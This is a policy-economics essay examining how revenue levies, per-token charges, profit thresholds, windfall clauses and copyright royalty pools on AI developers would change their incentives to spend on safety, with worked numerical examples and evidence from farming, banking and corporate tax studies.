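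The levy also weakens developers' motive to make models more capable, to the extent that they do so to increase sales. If capability research raised sales on the same square-root pattern, a 20% levy would cut it by 36%, the same percentage as for safety spending that raises sales. The developer would then spend less on safety, but its model would also be less capable and might be less dangerous. So a fall in safety spending under a revenue levy does not necessarily mean an equal rise in risk.

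Developers would probably pass on some of the levy in higher prices, though Irwin and colleagues list how much as an open question for economists. But higher prices do not restore the motive to make products safer. If a bank will pay $120 million more for a safer model, that sum includes the levy, so with a 20% levy the developer receives $96 million.

The levy would also widen the shortfall in Tsoy's model, where a provider that got half of its customers' gain did about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. If bargaining over fees still divided the gain as before, a 20% levy on those fees would leave the provider with 40% of the gain, and by the same formulas it would do about 16% of the best amount of training.

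### A percentage of the price or a fixed charge per token

A fixed charge per token affects safety spending differently from the percentage levy discussed so far. The difference depends on whether safety lets the developer raise its prices or sell more tokens.

If a developer sells 300 trillion tokens a year at $2 per million, its revenue is $600 million. A 20% levy and a fixed charge of 40 cents per million tokens would each collect $120 million. Suppose a $100 million safety programme makes the model good enough to sell the same number of tokens at $2.40 per million, which raises revenue by $120 million. The percentage levy takes $24 million of the increase, leaving $96 million, so the programme loses money. The fixed charge takes none of it, because the number of tokens is the same, and the developer goes ahead. If the programme instead brings in $120 million by attracting new customers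 at the old price, the developer sells 60 trillion more tokens. The fixed charge then also takes $24 million, and the programme loses money under either levy.

The economist Yoram Barzel made the general argument in *An Alternative Approach to the Analysis of Taxation* (1976). A product has many features, and a tax per unit defines the unit by only a few of them. Sellers respond by putting more of the other, untaxed features into each unit. A tax on the price falls on every feature that buyers pay for, so sellers have less reason to add any of them.

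Much of the evidence came from cigarettes, which American states tax by the pack. Russell Sobel and Thomas Garrett found in *Taxation and Product Quality* (1997) that cheap generic brands had a smaller share of the market where the tax per pack was higher. That fits Barzel's argument, though it shows a change in which brands people bought rather than manufacturers improving their products.

### When better means safer

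"Quality" in this literature means whatever buyers will pay more for, which in AI includes some kinds of safety. A company that lets a model handle its files, for example, will pay more for one that doesn't delete or leak them. A fixed charge discourages this kind of safety less than a percentage levy does, as long as the benefit raises the price.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. A precaution that stops a model from helping someone attack a power grid may add nothing to the model's price. In that case R′(s) is zero, and neither kind of charge directly alters the decision. Sometimes R′(s) is negative, because a model that refuses dangerous requests also annoys some paying customers. A percentage levy slightly reduces what the developer loses from those missed sales.

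Quality can also make a product more harmful. In *The Compensating Behavior of Smokers* (1998), William Evans and Matthew Farrelly found that smokers in high-tax states smoked fewer cigarettes but chose ones with more tar and nicotine, so their total daily intake was no lower. The tax per cigarette favoured cigarettes that delivered more of both what smokers wanted and what harmed them. A fixed charge per token might likewise favour models that do more with each token, which could simply mean more capable models.

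A fixed charge per token could also affect how people supervise AI models. Many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read these for signs of trouble. The charge would give developers a reason to train models to reason in fewer, denser tokens, which people may find harder to follow. Nobody has tested whether it would have this effect, and developers already want shorter reasoning because it saves computing power.

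Some precautions use tokens. If a second model reads every answer before the customer sees it, the developer processes more tokens without selling more. In the example above, a check that adds a tenth to the token count would add $12 million to the levy under the fixed charge if the law counted every token processed. It would add nothing to a levy set as a percentage of sales. A legislature that wants a fixed charge could avoid this increase by counting only the tokens that customers buy.

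### A test with tenant farmers

No experiment has changed the share of revenue that an AI developer keeps, but economists have studied the same incentive among farmers who pay their rent as a share of the harvest. These farmers supply the labour and extra fertilizer but keep only part of the resulting crop, just as a developer under a revenue levy pays for testing but keeps only part of the revenue from sales.

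Comparisons between ordinary tenants and owners are hard to learn much from, because the two groups may differ in skill and their land may differ in quality. Konrad Burchardi, Selim Gulesci and colleagues avoided this problem with a field experiment in Uganda, described in *Moral Hazard* (2019). The development organisation BRAC rented plots to women who had all agreed to hand over half their harvest. The researchers then randomly assigned the tenants to different terms. One group kept half the harvest, as agreed, a second kept three quarters, and a third kept half and also received a cash payment that did not depend on its own harvest.

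The tenants who kept three quarters of their output produced 60% more than those who kept half. They used more inputs and grew riskier crops. The cash payments had at most a small effect on output, so the tenants who kept more worked their land harder mainly because they kept more of each extra bag of produce, rather than because they were richer.

Raising the kept share by half increased the farmers' output by 60%, close to the 50% increase in sales that the square-root example implies. If sales from safety spending responded as strongly to the kept share as the farmers' output did, a 3% levy would reduce them by about 3.5% and a 20% levy by about 23%. This is a rough extrapolation from a very large change in the terms of small farms to a small change in the terms of large companies.

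Farm work resembles safety work in that both cost money before they bring in any, and an outsider can't easily see how well either is done. But a farmer can weigh the harvest within months, while a developer may never know which tests won a customer or prevented an accident. More importantly, the landlord took a share of nearly everything the tenants' effort produced, whereas a revenue levy takes no share of avoided damages or of a clear conscience. The experiment is therefore decent evidence about safety work that developers do in order to sell, but it has little bearing on safety work they do for other reasons.

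A tenant who keeps less of a good harvest also has less reason to plant riskier crops. Similarly, a levy on revenue could lead a developer to release fewer reckless products, or to pursue fewer speculative safety research projects.

### Amodei's 3% and the American bills

Amodei's suggestion is the simplest of the current proposals. Osmonbekov reports that the government would take 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, to be "redistributed in some way". Amodei called it a reasonable solution, although it went against his economic interest. At 3%, the levy would change few decisions about safety work that raises revenue. It would stop only those programmes that bring in between $100 million and $103.1 million in revenue for every $100 million spent, and few managers can forecast sales that precisely.

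It remains a suggestion, and his later proposals are less specific. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). The company tax could fall on profit, which would encourage safety spending that developers make because they believe in it, or on revenue, which would discourage safety spending that brings in sales. In the same essay, he argued for compulsory testing and audits before release, like those for aircraft. If that were law, developers would have to pay for the tests under any levy, so a revenue levy would do less damage to safety spending.

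Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* is the most developed of the American plans. It went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, 2026) and, like the Sanders bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes first. At the starting rates, a company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater.

PRIA's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, explains that the value of tokens means their fair market value. The token tax is therefore a percentage, not a fixed charge. At the starting rates, it would exceed the revenue tax only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its revenue, so a developer that sells its tokens at market prices would face a 3% revenue levy.

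Developers that give away a lot of usage could owe tax on the value of their tokens instead of on their revenue. If a company had $10 billion of revenue but processed tokens worth $20 billion because many of its users paid nothing, it would owe $400 million on tokens instead of $300 million on revenue. Withdrawing a free product that used $1 billion worth of tokens would then save it $20 million in tax. So the bill would make it slightly cheaper to withdraw a risky product even if the product earned nothing.

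The starting rates apply only while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%. Above that, the rates rise with unemployment. A developer that invests in a safer product today therefore can't know what share of the later sales revenue it will keep. It may expect to keep the smallest share if AI is displacing workers quickly, which is presumably also when AI is most capable.

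The bill treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differently. A company that deploys such a model would pay the tax only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A developer that only publishes a model would not owe tax on what others do with it, so the levy would give it no direct reason to change its safety spending before publication.

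The effect of a levy also depends on whether companies can deduct it. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii drafted a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, which *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) described in March. "Non-deductible" presumably means that a company could not subtract the levy from its profit when calculating its income tax. If so, a 3% levy would affect a profitable company's safety decisions as much as a deductible levy of 3.8%, given the 21% federal income tax rate. Deductibility would make no difference to a company that makes losses and owes no income tax.

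Leddy reports that Senator Wyden's draft would charge data centre operators on their gross receipts. If the rate were 3% and operators passed the full cost on to customers, a safety team that now rents $100 million of computing would pay $103.1 million for it. A levy on another company's revenue can therefore directly raise the cost of safety research, even when that research brings in no sales.

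### A token tax for consumers only

Irwin and colleagues propose charging AI developers a percentage of the billed price of the tokens they sell. They would exempt sales to other businesses and small AI companies, and they suggest that governments might wait to impose the charge until AI is transforming the economy. They offer the plan as a research agenda, and no government has adopted it. They do not discuss safety spending, but their design would affect it.

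The exemption for businesses matters most because banks, hospitals and law firms are probably the customers most willing to pay for a safer model, and revenue from them would not be taxed. A developer would keep everything it earned by making its models safer for these clients, but only 90% of what it earned by making a chatbot safer for the public. Where the same safety training serves both, the effective rate would be between zero and 10%, depending on who the customers were.

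Irwin and colleagues also propose a fallback for when auditors can't verify a token count. The government would charge a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. A developer that paid the standard amount could add a safety check to each answer without raising its bill, at least until officials updated the average. A charge on every token penalizes such checks, and the fallback would remove that penalty, although it is meant to stop companies from cheating.

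They mostly prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, partly because more efficient software would reduce the tax on computing without reducing the value of the output. Safety is another reason to prefer a tax on tokens, because a tax on all computing would fall on experiments that look for flaws in a model as heavily as on training a new one, while a tax on sales leaves experiments untaxed.

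### India's royalty pool

Royalty pools are justified differently, as payment for the use of copyrighted works. But a developer that owes a percentage of its revenue faces the same choice about safety whether the money goes to authors or to the treasury.

India has the most detailed government proposal. On December 8, 2025, a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper titled *One Nation, One Licence, One Payment*. Developers would get an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from AI systems trained on such works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* adds that the royalty would also apply to systems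 developers had already trained and were earning money from.

Because the royalty covers worldwide revenue, it would also affect safety decisions outside India. At an illustrative rate of 2%, a developer that made its model safer to win European customers would keep 98 cents of each dollar they paid. With worldwide sales of $10 billion, it would owe $200 million, and it might leave India if it earned less than that there.

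According to the government's announcement on TaxTMI, developers would owe nothing until they began to sell. Holding a model back for testing would therefore postpone the royalty along with the revenue. The royalty would be the same percentage however many works a developer used. A company that removed dangerous material from its training data would therefore save no royalties by using fewer works, though it would owe less if the weaker model sold less. If the fee were charged for each work, the removal would reduce it slightly. Developers would have to submit a form listing their training data, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2025). Safety evaluators might also find the form useful if they could see it.

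The plan has stalled. The government extended its consultation to February 6, 2026 (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). The committee had promised a second paper, on copyright in what AI systems produce, by that month. In October the paper was months overdue and the committee had gone quiet (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026). Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, had already dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying unless the copyright owner had opted out.

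A court has since weakened the case for a compulsory payment. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while their lawsuit continues. The judge provisionally found that training on the articles was fair dealing and did not infringe copyright. Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the ruling does not settle whether the law can ever require licences. But developers that may already train for free have little reason to welcome a royalty, and the government would probably need new legislation to impose one.

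Polcz doubts that such a pool could work anywhere. In the Tax Notes interview, she says that music licensing pools deal with one industry and mostly known owners, while AI models learn from blogs and forum posts whose authors nobody can identify. This makes the money harder to pay out than to collect, so a levy could affect developers' decisions for years before it compensates many authors.

The closest European counterpart to India's proposal comes from the think tank Open Future. It notes in *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) that its own plan also drops the need for permission to train and charges a percentage of revenue once a model is in use. It objects that India would pay only copyright owners, when AI affects a much wider range of people who produce and share information. The thirteen European governments that called for new copyright rules in December want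 developers to pay creators, but the EU has not yet proposed a royalty on revenue. If it does, a developer selling in both India and the EU could owe two percentages on the same sale. If each took 3%, the developer would keep 94 cents of every dollar that a safer product brought in.

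## Setting thresholds and loss rules so that postponing safety work does not pay

A profit levy is neutral only if its rate stays constant, and a threshold changes the rate for every company that grows past it. AI developers tend to lose money for years in the hope of large profits later, so most would start below any threshold and have a reason to postpone costs until they had passed it and could deduct them.

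### The windfall function

The windfall function that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched avoids one bad incentive but still leaves companies with an incentive to postpone safety work. It divides a company's annual profit into four bands, defined as shares of world output.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
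| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output divides them into three bands. It gives nothing from the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% and a fifth of the last 1%. The total is 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. In the dollar example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away $24 billion from the second band and $464 billion from the third, or $488 billion in total.

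The function meets their requirement that earning more should always leave the company better off, because no band's rate exceeds 50% and each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. Suppose instead that world output is $100 trillion and that a company whose profit passes 1% of it, or $1 trillion, must give away 20% of its entire profit. Just below that threshold, the company would keep about $991 billion. With a profit of $1.1 trillion it would keep only $880 billion, and it would have to earn about $1.24 trillion to keep as much as it would just below the threshold.

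The function has no such cliff, but the rate on the next dollar still jumps from 1% to 20%. A company just below that jump that expects to be above it next year would reduce its donations by $100 million if it spent $10 billion on safety research now, and by $2 billion if it waited. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company's profits are unlikely to go straight from the lowest band to the third, so it would have years of practice with small donations before it owed large ones. But during those years it could also anticipate the 20% rate and postpone safety spending until that rate applied.

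The function also treats each year separately. At the same level of world output, a company that earns $500 billion one year and $1.5 trillion the next gives away $113 billion, while a company that earns $1 trillion in both years gives away $18 billion. So a company gains by evening out its profits, most easily by moving costs into its best years.

### Four years of one developer's accounts

The 20% band of the windfall function starts at profits of 1% of world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned so much. A tax would probably apply such a rate at much lower profits. The accounts below, in billions of dollars, are for a hypothetical developer that faces a 20% levy on profit above $10 billion a year.

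| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 30 | 80 | 150 |
| Safety spending | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Other costs | 14 | 32 | 60 | 90 |
| Profit | −4.5 | −3 | 18 | 56 |
| Levy without loss carry-forward | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Levy with loss carry-forward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.2 |

Suppose the developer moves $500 million of safety work from year 2 to year 3 and cannot carry losses forward. Its year 2 loss shrinks to $2.5 billion, but it owes no levy that year either way. Its year 3 profit falls to $17.5 billion, which reduces its levy from $1.6 billion to $1.5 billion. Delaying the work by a year therefore saves the developer $100 million, a fifth of the work's cost.

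With a carry-forward, the developer can set the $7.5 billion it lost in the first two years against its profit in year 3. That leaves $10.5 billion, of which only $500 million is above the threshold, so it owes $100 million. If it postpones the $500 million of safety work from year 2 to year 3, its past losses fall by $500 million, its year 3 costs rise by the same amount, and it still owes $100 million. Postponing now saves it only interest. A developer that spends in year 2 waits a year for its $100 million reduction in the levy, which costs it $10 million at 10% interest.

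A carry-forward only helps a company that makes losses. If the developer had earned $6 billion in year 2, safety spending would have cut that profit to $5.5 billion, and the developer would have had no levy to reduce and no loss to carry forward. The reward for waiting would again be $100 million. Developers that are profitable but still below the threshold may therefore be the most tempted to wait, and many successful developers would pass through that stage.

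The formula from the earlier derivation shows how much the gap in rates matters when safety work done now brings in money later. Let t₀ be the rate at which the developer can deduct the cost and t₁ the rate on the later profit. If it cares only about money, and leaving interest aside, it spends until

(1 − t₁)b′(s) = 1 − t₀.

When the two rates are equal, they cancel, and in the running example, where the benefit is 20√s, the developer spends $100 million. If it can deduct nothing now and will owe 20% later, each dollar has to bring back $1.25, and it spends $64 million. If it will owe 50% later, each dollar has to bring back $2, and it spends $25 million. Under the windfall function, a company moving from the 1% band to the 20% band would spend about $65 million. These amounts depend on the shape of b(s), but spending always falls as the gap between the rates widens.

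### A future levy and the cost of a disaster

Much safety work brings in no revenue. Its value to the owners is that it helps the company survive to make money later. A future levy reduces that value, because it takes part of the profits that a disaster would have destroyed.

Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $100 billion of future profit, and safety work now would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. Without a levy, the work is worth $1 billion to the owners. If a levy will take half of the future profit, the work is worth $500 million to them. A safety programme that costs $700 million would therefore be a good investment for them only without the levy.

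The remedy is the same as for postponement. If the developer could deduct the $700 million at the 50% rate, the owners would bear $350 million and go ahead. At only 20%, they would bear $560 million and decline. But a deduction that a company can use only after it becomes profitable is worth less than its stated rate. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of ever using a 50% deduction, the deduction is worth 25 cents on the dollar. The owners then bear $525 million on average, which is still too much for them to go ahead.

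A future levy can also make an early release more attractive. Suppose releasing early would bring in an extra $700 million of profit this year but raise the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, which would reduce the owners' expected later profit by $1 billion. Without a levy, releasing early would lose them $300 million on average, so they wait. If the levy takes half of later profit but none of this year's, they would gain $700 million and lose only $500 million on average, so they release early. If the levy takes half of the profit in both periods, they would gain $350 million and lose $500 million on average, so they wait.

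The windfall function would reduce what owners stand to lose in a disaster by much less than this. They would keep about 90% of a profit of $5 trillion a year, so a precaution against losing it that would be worth $1 billion to them without the clause would still be worth about $900 million. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause should hardly affect a company's incentive to innovate today, because profits of that size are so unlikely that they make up very little of the company's present value. The same reasoning applies to the incentive to be careful, but it gets weaker as the company comes closer to a windfall, which is probably also when its systems could do the most damage.

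A revenue levy that starts later has a similar effect, and it takes the largest share of future profit from developers with thin margins.

Rising rates also favour caution in one way. Suppose a developer can choose between a certain profit of $10 billion and an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. Under a 20% levy on profit above $10 billion, it would owe nothing on the certain profit, but the gamble would leave it $9 billion on average instead of $10 billion. So a threshold discourages gambles by companies that are already doing well, but not by a company whose best outcome would still fall below the threshold.

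### Banks with less to lose

Nobody has measured whether AI developers become less careful when they expect to keep less of their future profit, but economists have studied the question in banks. When a bank fails, government insurance repays most depositors, so depositors have little reason to check how safely it operates. The owners limit their risk-taking partly because they would lose the bank's future profits if it failed. Economists call these future profits the bank's charter value or franchise value.

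In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition had reduced the value of American bank charters and so led banks to take more risk and hold less capital. According to the 1988 working paper of the same title, the data covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that risk rose as charter values fell. This might help to explain why deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years before serious trouble came in the 1980s, when almost 100 American banks failed in an average year.

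Later work supports the finding, with some exceptions. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) followed more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Those with more franchise value held more capital and had less risky asset portfolios. They were about as willing as other banks to make risky loans, but they spread their lending more widely. The difference in overall risk appeared in every year except 1989.

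Demsetz and colleagues also describe how American thrifts, the savings institutions that specialise in home loans, lost much of their capital and expected future profits in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Their owners had little reason to rebuild, and many used insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Many thrifts then failed, and taxpayers paid for the bailout.

Comparing banks at a single moment can mislead, because a badly run bank may have both poor prospects and high risk. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, avoided part of this problem by studying Texas thrifts when falling oil prices and a change in federal tax law brought down the state's property market. The shock came from outside the thrifts and wiped out their current profits. Afterwards, thrifts with good prospects tended to cut their risks, while those with poor prospects were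 more likely to gamble. If developers behave the same way, a levy on future profit would reduce care most at companies that were already struggling.

Gan also notes that other researchers got mixed results. Two earlier studies found the relationship in some years but not others, and a third found that well-capitalised banks did not behave as the theory predicts. Measurement is part of the problem, because most of this work estimates future profit by comparing a bank's market value with the book value of its assets, and the market value also includes what the government's guarantee is worth to the owners.

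In all of these studies, something other than a levy reduced the banks' prospects. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, which compares 251 banks in 36 countries, comes closest to studying a levy. Banks in countries with tighter restrictions had lower charter values and took more risk, so government policy can apparently have the same effect as competition. But governments may also restrict banks more where they are already reckless, and the comparison can't easily rule that out.

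The theory is also mixed. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which thinner margins bring a bank closer to failure, and the bank may respond by choosing safer loans. Failure still becomes more likely, because the bank has less to absorb its losses. A levy that left a developer short of cash could likewise make its managers more cautious and the company more likely to fail.

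The effect also seems to fade when regulators supervise closely. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that charter value restrained American banks strongly early in the period after the mid-1980s and less strongly later, after banks had built up capital and supervision had tightened. AI developers do not have to hold capital against the harm they might cause, so they may be more like the banks of the earlier years. The banking studies make it plausible that a large future levy would reduce care, but they do not show by how much. A levy at a constant rate also makes a matching cut in the reward for gambling, whereas a fall in charter value does not.

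### How much companies move between years

The evidence on postponement is better, because governments often announce a change in tax rates before it takes effect. The clearest American cases are two cuts in the corporate tax rate. Before a cut takes effect, companies have a reason to claim costs early and report income late. A developer that expects to start paying a levy later has the opposite incentive, to claim costs late and report income early.

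After the Tax Reform Act of 1986, the first cut lowered the rate in stages from 46% to 34% by mid-1988. Scholes, Wilson and Wolfson (1992), in *Firms' Responses to Anticipated Reductions in Tax Rates*, found that companies moved profit from the quarter just before a cut into the quarter after it. The 812 firms in the sample deferred nearly $20 billion in sales, about $25 million per firm, and saved an average of about $500,000 each. These amounts are modest for large companies, and Scholes and colleagues stress the obstacles to deferral. Changing the date of a sale also changes the buyer's tax, and either side may have business reasons to refuse.

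The second cut, from 35% to 21%, took effect at the start of 2018. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Corporate Tax Receipts and Corporate Tax Liabilities* (2020) examined the returns of 50 very large American companies. In 2017 their income grew by 3.8% and their deductions by almost 11%, so their net income fell from $265 billion to $173 billion. Their regular tax bill fell by 38%. Deductions for contributions to employee benefit programmes rose by 9% in 2017 and fell by almost 15% in 2018. Deductions for salaries grew by more than 10% in 2017, compared with 4% in both 2016 and 2018.

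Not all of this was a response to the tax cut, and the committee's staff warn that a few of the 50 companies may be skewing the totals. Dowd, Giosa and Willingham used a wider sample of tax returns in *Corporate Behavioral Responses to the TCJA for Tax Years 2017-2018* (2020) and found the same pattern on a smaller scale. They estimate elasticities of −0.11 for income and 0.08 for deductions, which means that a 10% higher tax rate goes with roughly 1.1% less reported income and 0.8% more deductions.

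Companies did some of this on paper, by changing the accounting method that decides when a cost counts. A developer that did the same with its safety costs would reduce its levy without reducing safety. The concern is with companies that move the activity itself. Pension contributions are the clearest example. *Pension contributions and tax-based incentives* (2020) estimates that the 2017 tax cut led American companies to pay an extra $3 billion into their larger pension plans that year. By 2018 the effect had reversed, so the companies had changed only the timing of their contributions.

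A pension fund that gets its money a year late loses only a year's return. Safety work may lose far more from a delay, since testing after a release can't prevent harm the release has already done. But a developer can't postpone tests it needs to launch a product, so the work most at risk of delay is work with no deadline, such as long-term research, hiring and better security.

The gap in rates would also be larger than in either reform. The 1986 reform cut the rate by 12 percentage points and the 2017 reform cut it by 14. A developer that crosses the threshold in the example goes from zero to 20%, and a company that enters the third band of the windfall function goes from 1% to 20%. But a company that delays a deduction on paper loses interest, whereas in both reforms companies gained interest by shifting deductions. At 10% interest, a deduction at 20% this year is worth more than one at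 21% next year. So a small rise in the rate might cause almost no shifting of this kind, and a jump from zero might cause a lot.

### Rules that take away the reward for waiting

The table applies several remedies to the four-year accounts. The last column shows how much the levy adds to the developer's gain from postponing $500 million of safety work from year 2 to year 3, apart from the usual benefit of paying later. The calculations use a 10% interest rate.

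| Rule | Total levy over four years | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No relief for early costs | $10.8 billion | $100 million |
| Loss carry-forward | $9.3 billion | $10 million |
| Loss carry-forward with interest | $9.0 billion | None |
| Immediate refund of 20% of each loss | $9.3 billion, after paying out $1.5 billion | None |
| Later credit for early safety costs, with interest | $10.5 billion | None |
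| One levy on all four years together | $5.3 billion | $10 million |

A plain carry-forward removes nine tenths of the reward for postponing safety work, at a cost of $1.5 billion. The rule should apply a company's losses only to profit above the threshold and let the company keep the rest for later years. Otherwise, a developer with larger losses would use up some of them on profit below the threshold, which the levy doesn't tax anyway.

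American income tax lets companies carry losses forward indefinitely, but the losses can offset no more than 80% of a year's taxable income. The Joint Committee on Taxation notes that this cap makes the relief slower and less valuable. A levy that copied the cap would bring back part of the reward for postponing safety work.

Adding interest removes the remaining $10 million, but the legislature has to choose the rate. Developers still gain a little by waiting if the rate is too low, and if it is too high they gain by running up costs early, whether or not the money is well spent. No single rate suits every developer, because one that may never use its losses needs more compensation than one that is sure to use them. A rate high enough to compensate a company with an even chance of success would overpay the companies that succeed.

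Refunds solve this problem, because a developer gets its money at once and keeps it even if it later fails. But in the example, the government would pay out $900 million in year 1 and $600 million in year 2, before the levy had raised anything. If the company closed in year 3, the government would never get the money back. The public might also object to paying refunds to some of the best-funded companies in the world. Refunds would also be hard to offer under a windfall clause, because the fund that receives the donations would have little money until some company earned a windfall.

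Until 2018, American companies could also carry a loss back two years and reclaim tax they had already paid. Such a rule helps an established company that has a bad year, but not a young developer that has never paid any levy. According to the Joint Committee, the rule also gave companies a reason to bunch their losses into one year to get a larger refund.

The cheapest remedy is a credit for safety costs only. The developer records what it spends on safety in the years when it owes no levy, and subtracts 20% of the total, with interest, from its first levy bill. In the example, the credit costs about $340 million, because the developer spent only $1.5 billion on safety in the first two years. Unlike a carry-forward, the credit also works for a company that is profitable but below the threshold.

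The credit requires someone to decide which costs count as safety, which gives developers a reason to relabel other costs. It also gives nothing for safety measures that never appear as a cost. If the developer holds a model back in year 2 and loses $600 million of profit, a safety credit saves it nothing, whereas an ordinary carry-forward adds that $600 million to its losses and later saves it $120 million.

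With a schedule like the windfall function, the rules also have to set the rate at which the credit counts. A company that had to use the credit in the first year it owed anything would save only one cent per dollar of safety spending, and would save more by postponing that spending until it reached the 20% band. To remove the reward for waiting, the rules would have to let the company save the credit for the highest band it reached, where the credit would cost the recipients of the donations the most.

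A legislature could instead charge the levy once on several years' combined earnings. Over four years the developer earns $66.5 billion, and with a threshold of $40 billion for the whole period it would owe $5.3 billion. The year in which the developer did its safety work would no longer matter, apart from interest. Lowering the threshold to $12.5 billion for the period, or about $3.1 billion a year, would bring the levy back to $10.8 billion. But smaller developers would then have to pay, and the government would receive nothing until year 4. A developer near the end of one period could still gain by pushing costs into the next, if it expected to earn more then.

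The simplest design has no threshold. A levy of about 16% on all profit, with full carry-forward of losses, would also raise $10.8 billion from this developer over the four years. Its lower rate would make the gap between early and late years smaller than in the other designs, but it would lose the political appeal of taxing only very large profits.

All of these remedies except refunds are promises of future relief. A developer that expects a later legislature to cancel its carried-forward losses will postpone its safety work as if the relief did not exist.

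### When levies and taxes add up to more than 100%

A company that owes one levy will usually owe others, and the schedules can add up in ways none of their designers intended. The pseudonymous writer Larks points out in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the windfall clause applies to profit before income tax, while American tax law usually lets a company deduct donations only up to 10% of its income. If governments also raised corporate taxes sharply in response to advanced AI, the clause and the taxes together could take more than the company earned. Larks presents this as a curiosity, but it would violate the requirement that earning more always leave a company better off.

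Donations and tax would together take more than a company's next dollar of profit only if the tax rate were far above today's federal rate of 21%. In the top band of the windfall function, the company gives away 50 cents of that dollar. If it has used up its allowance for donations, it can deduct only 10 cents and pays tax on the other 90. At 21%, the tax is about 19 cents, and the company keeps 31. The total would exceed a dollar only if the tax rate were above about 56%, or about 89% in the 20% band.

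If the combined rate on the next dollar were above 100%, a developer would make money by spending more on safety. At 110%, for example, spending $100 million on safety would cut its payments by $110 million, leaving it $10 million better off. It would gain the same amount by spending the money on anything else it could deduct.

Larks proposes applying the clause to income after tax. With a tax rate of 60%, the company would give away half of the 40 cents left from each dollar and keep 20 cents. The combined rate could never reach 100% if each rate was below 100%, but every tax rise would leave less to distribute under the clause. The same approach works for any set of profit levies, provided that each applies to what remains after the previous ones.

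O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest releasing companies from their obligations if the clause and taxes together exceed some reasonable limit. This would need careful wording, because if crossing the limit cancelled the whole obligation, a company could gain by postponing safety work. Suppose the limit is 60% of profit, and a company pays 45% in tax and 14% under the clause. If postponing safety work raised this year's profit enough to take the clause's share to 16%, the company's total payments would drop from 59% to 45%. A clause that cancelled only the amount above 60% would avoid this drop.

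## Checking whether the payments would squeeze safety budgets

The formulas for profit and revenue levies assume that a developer can pay for any safety work it thinks worth doing. A company short of cash can't, so a levy could reduce its safety spending simply by taking money.

### How a payment turns into a cut

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come late and are hard to see. A developer that dismisses half of its sales staff loses revenue within months, but if it dismisses half of the people who look for dangerous behaviour in its models, nothing may go wrong for years. When something does, nobody may be able to show that those people would have prevented it. Managers with plenty of cash are also tempted to cut safety spending when they are about to miss a profit target that investors are watching.

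A levy would cause a cut in safety spending only if the payment fell due when the company couldn't easily borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, the safety work was optional, and other spending was harder to reduce. Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion, costs of $1.3 billion and $300 million in the bank, and can't raise more money this year. It can just pay its bills, but a 3% revenue levy would leave it $30 million short. Computing contracts that it can't cancel make up $1.1 billion of its costs, so the $30 million has to come out of the other $200 million, which includes $20 million for safety research. If it cuts everything in that $200 million by the same proportion, safety research loses $3 million. If managers first cut work that brings in no revenue, safety research could lose the whole $20 million. With another $100 million in the bank, the company wouldn't have to cut anything.

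A profit levy would take nothing from a loss-making developer, and a transfer of new shares would take no cash, so revenue levies, token taxes and royalties pose the greatest risk to its safety budget.

Once analysts know a levy's rate, they will presumably subtract the levy from their forecasts, so the company's profit targets will be no harder to meet than before. The pressure would come from unexpected payments, such as those under Casar's bill if unemployment suddenly rose.

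### Injuries at companies short of cash

Nobody has measured how a shortage of money affects AI developers' safety work, but economists have studied how it affects workplace injuries in other industries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched American injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

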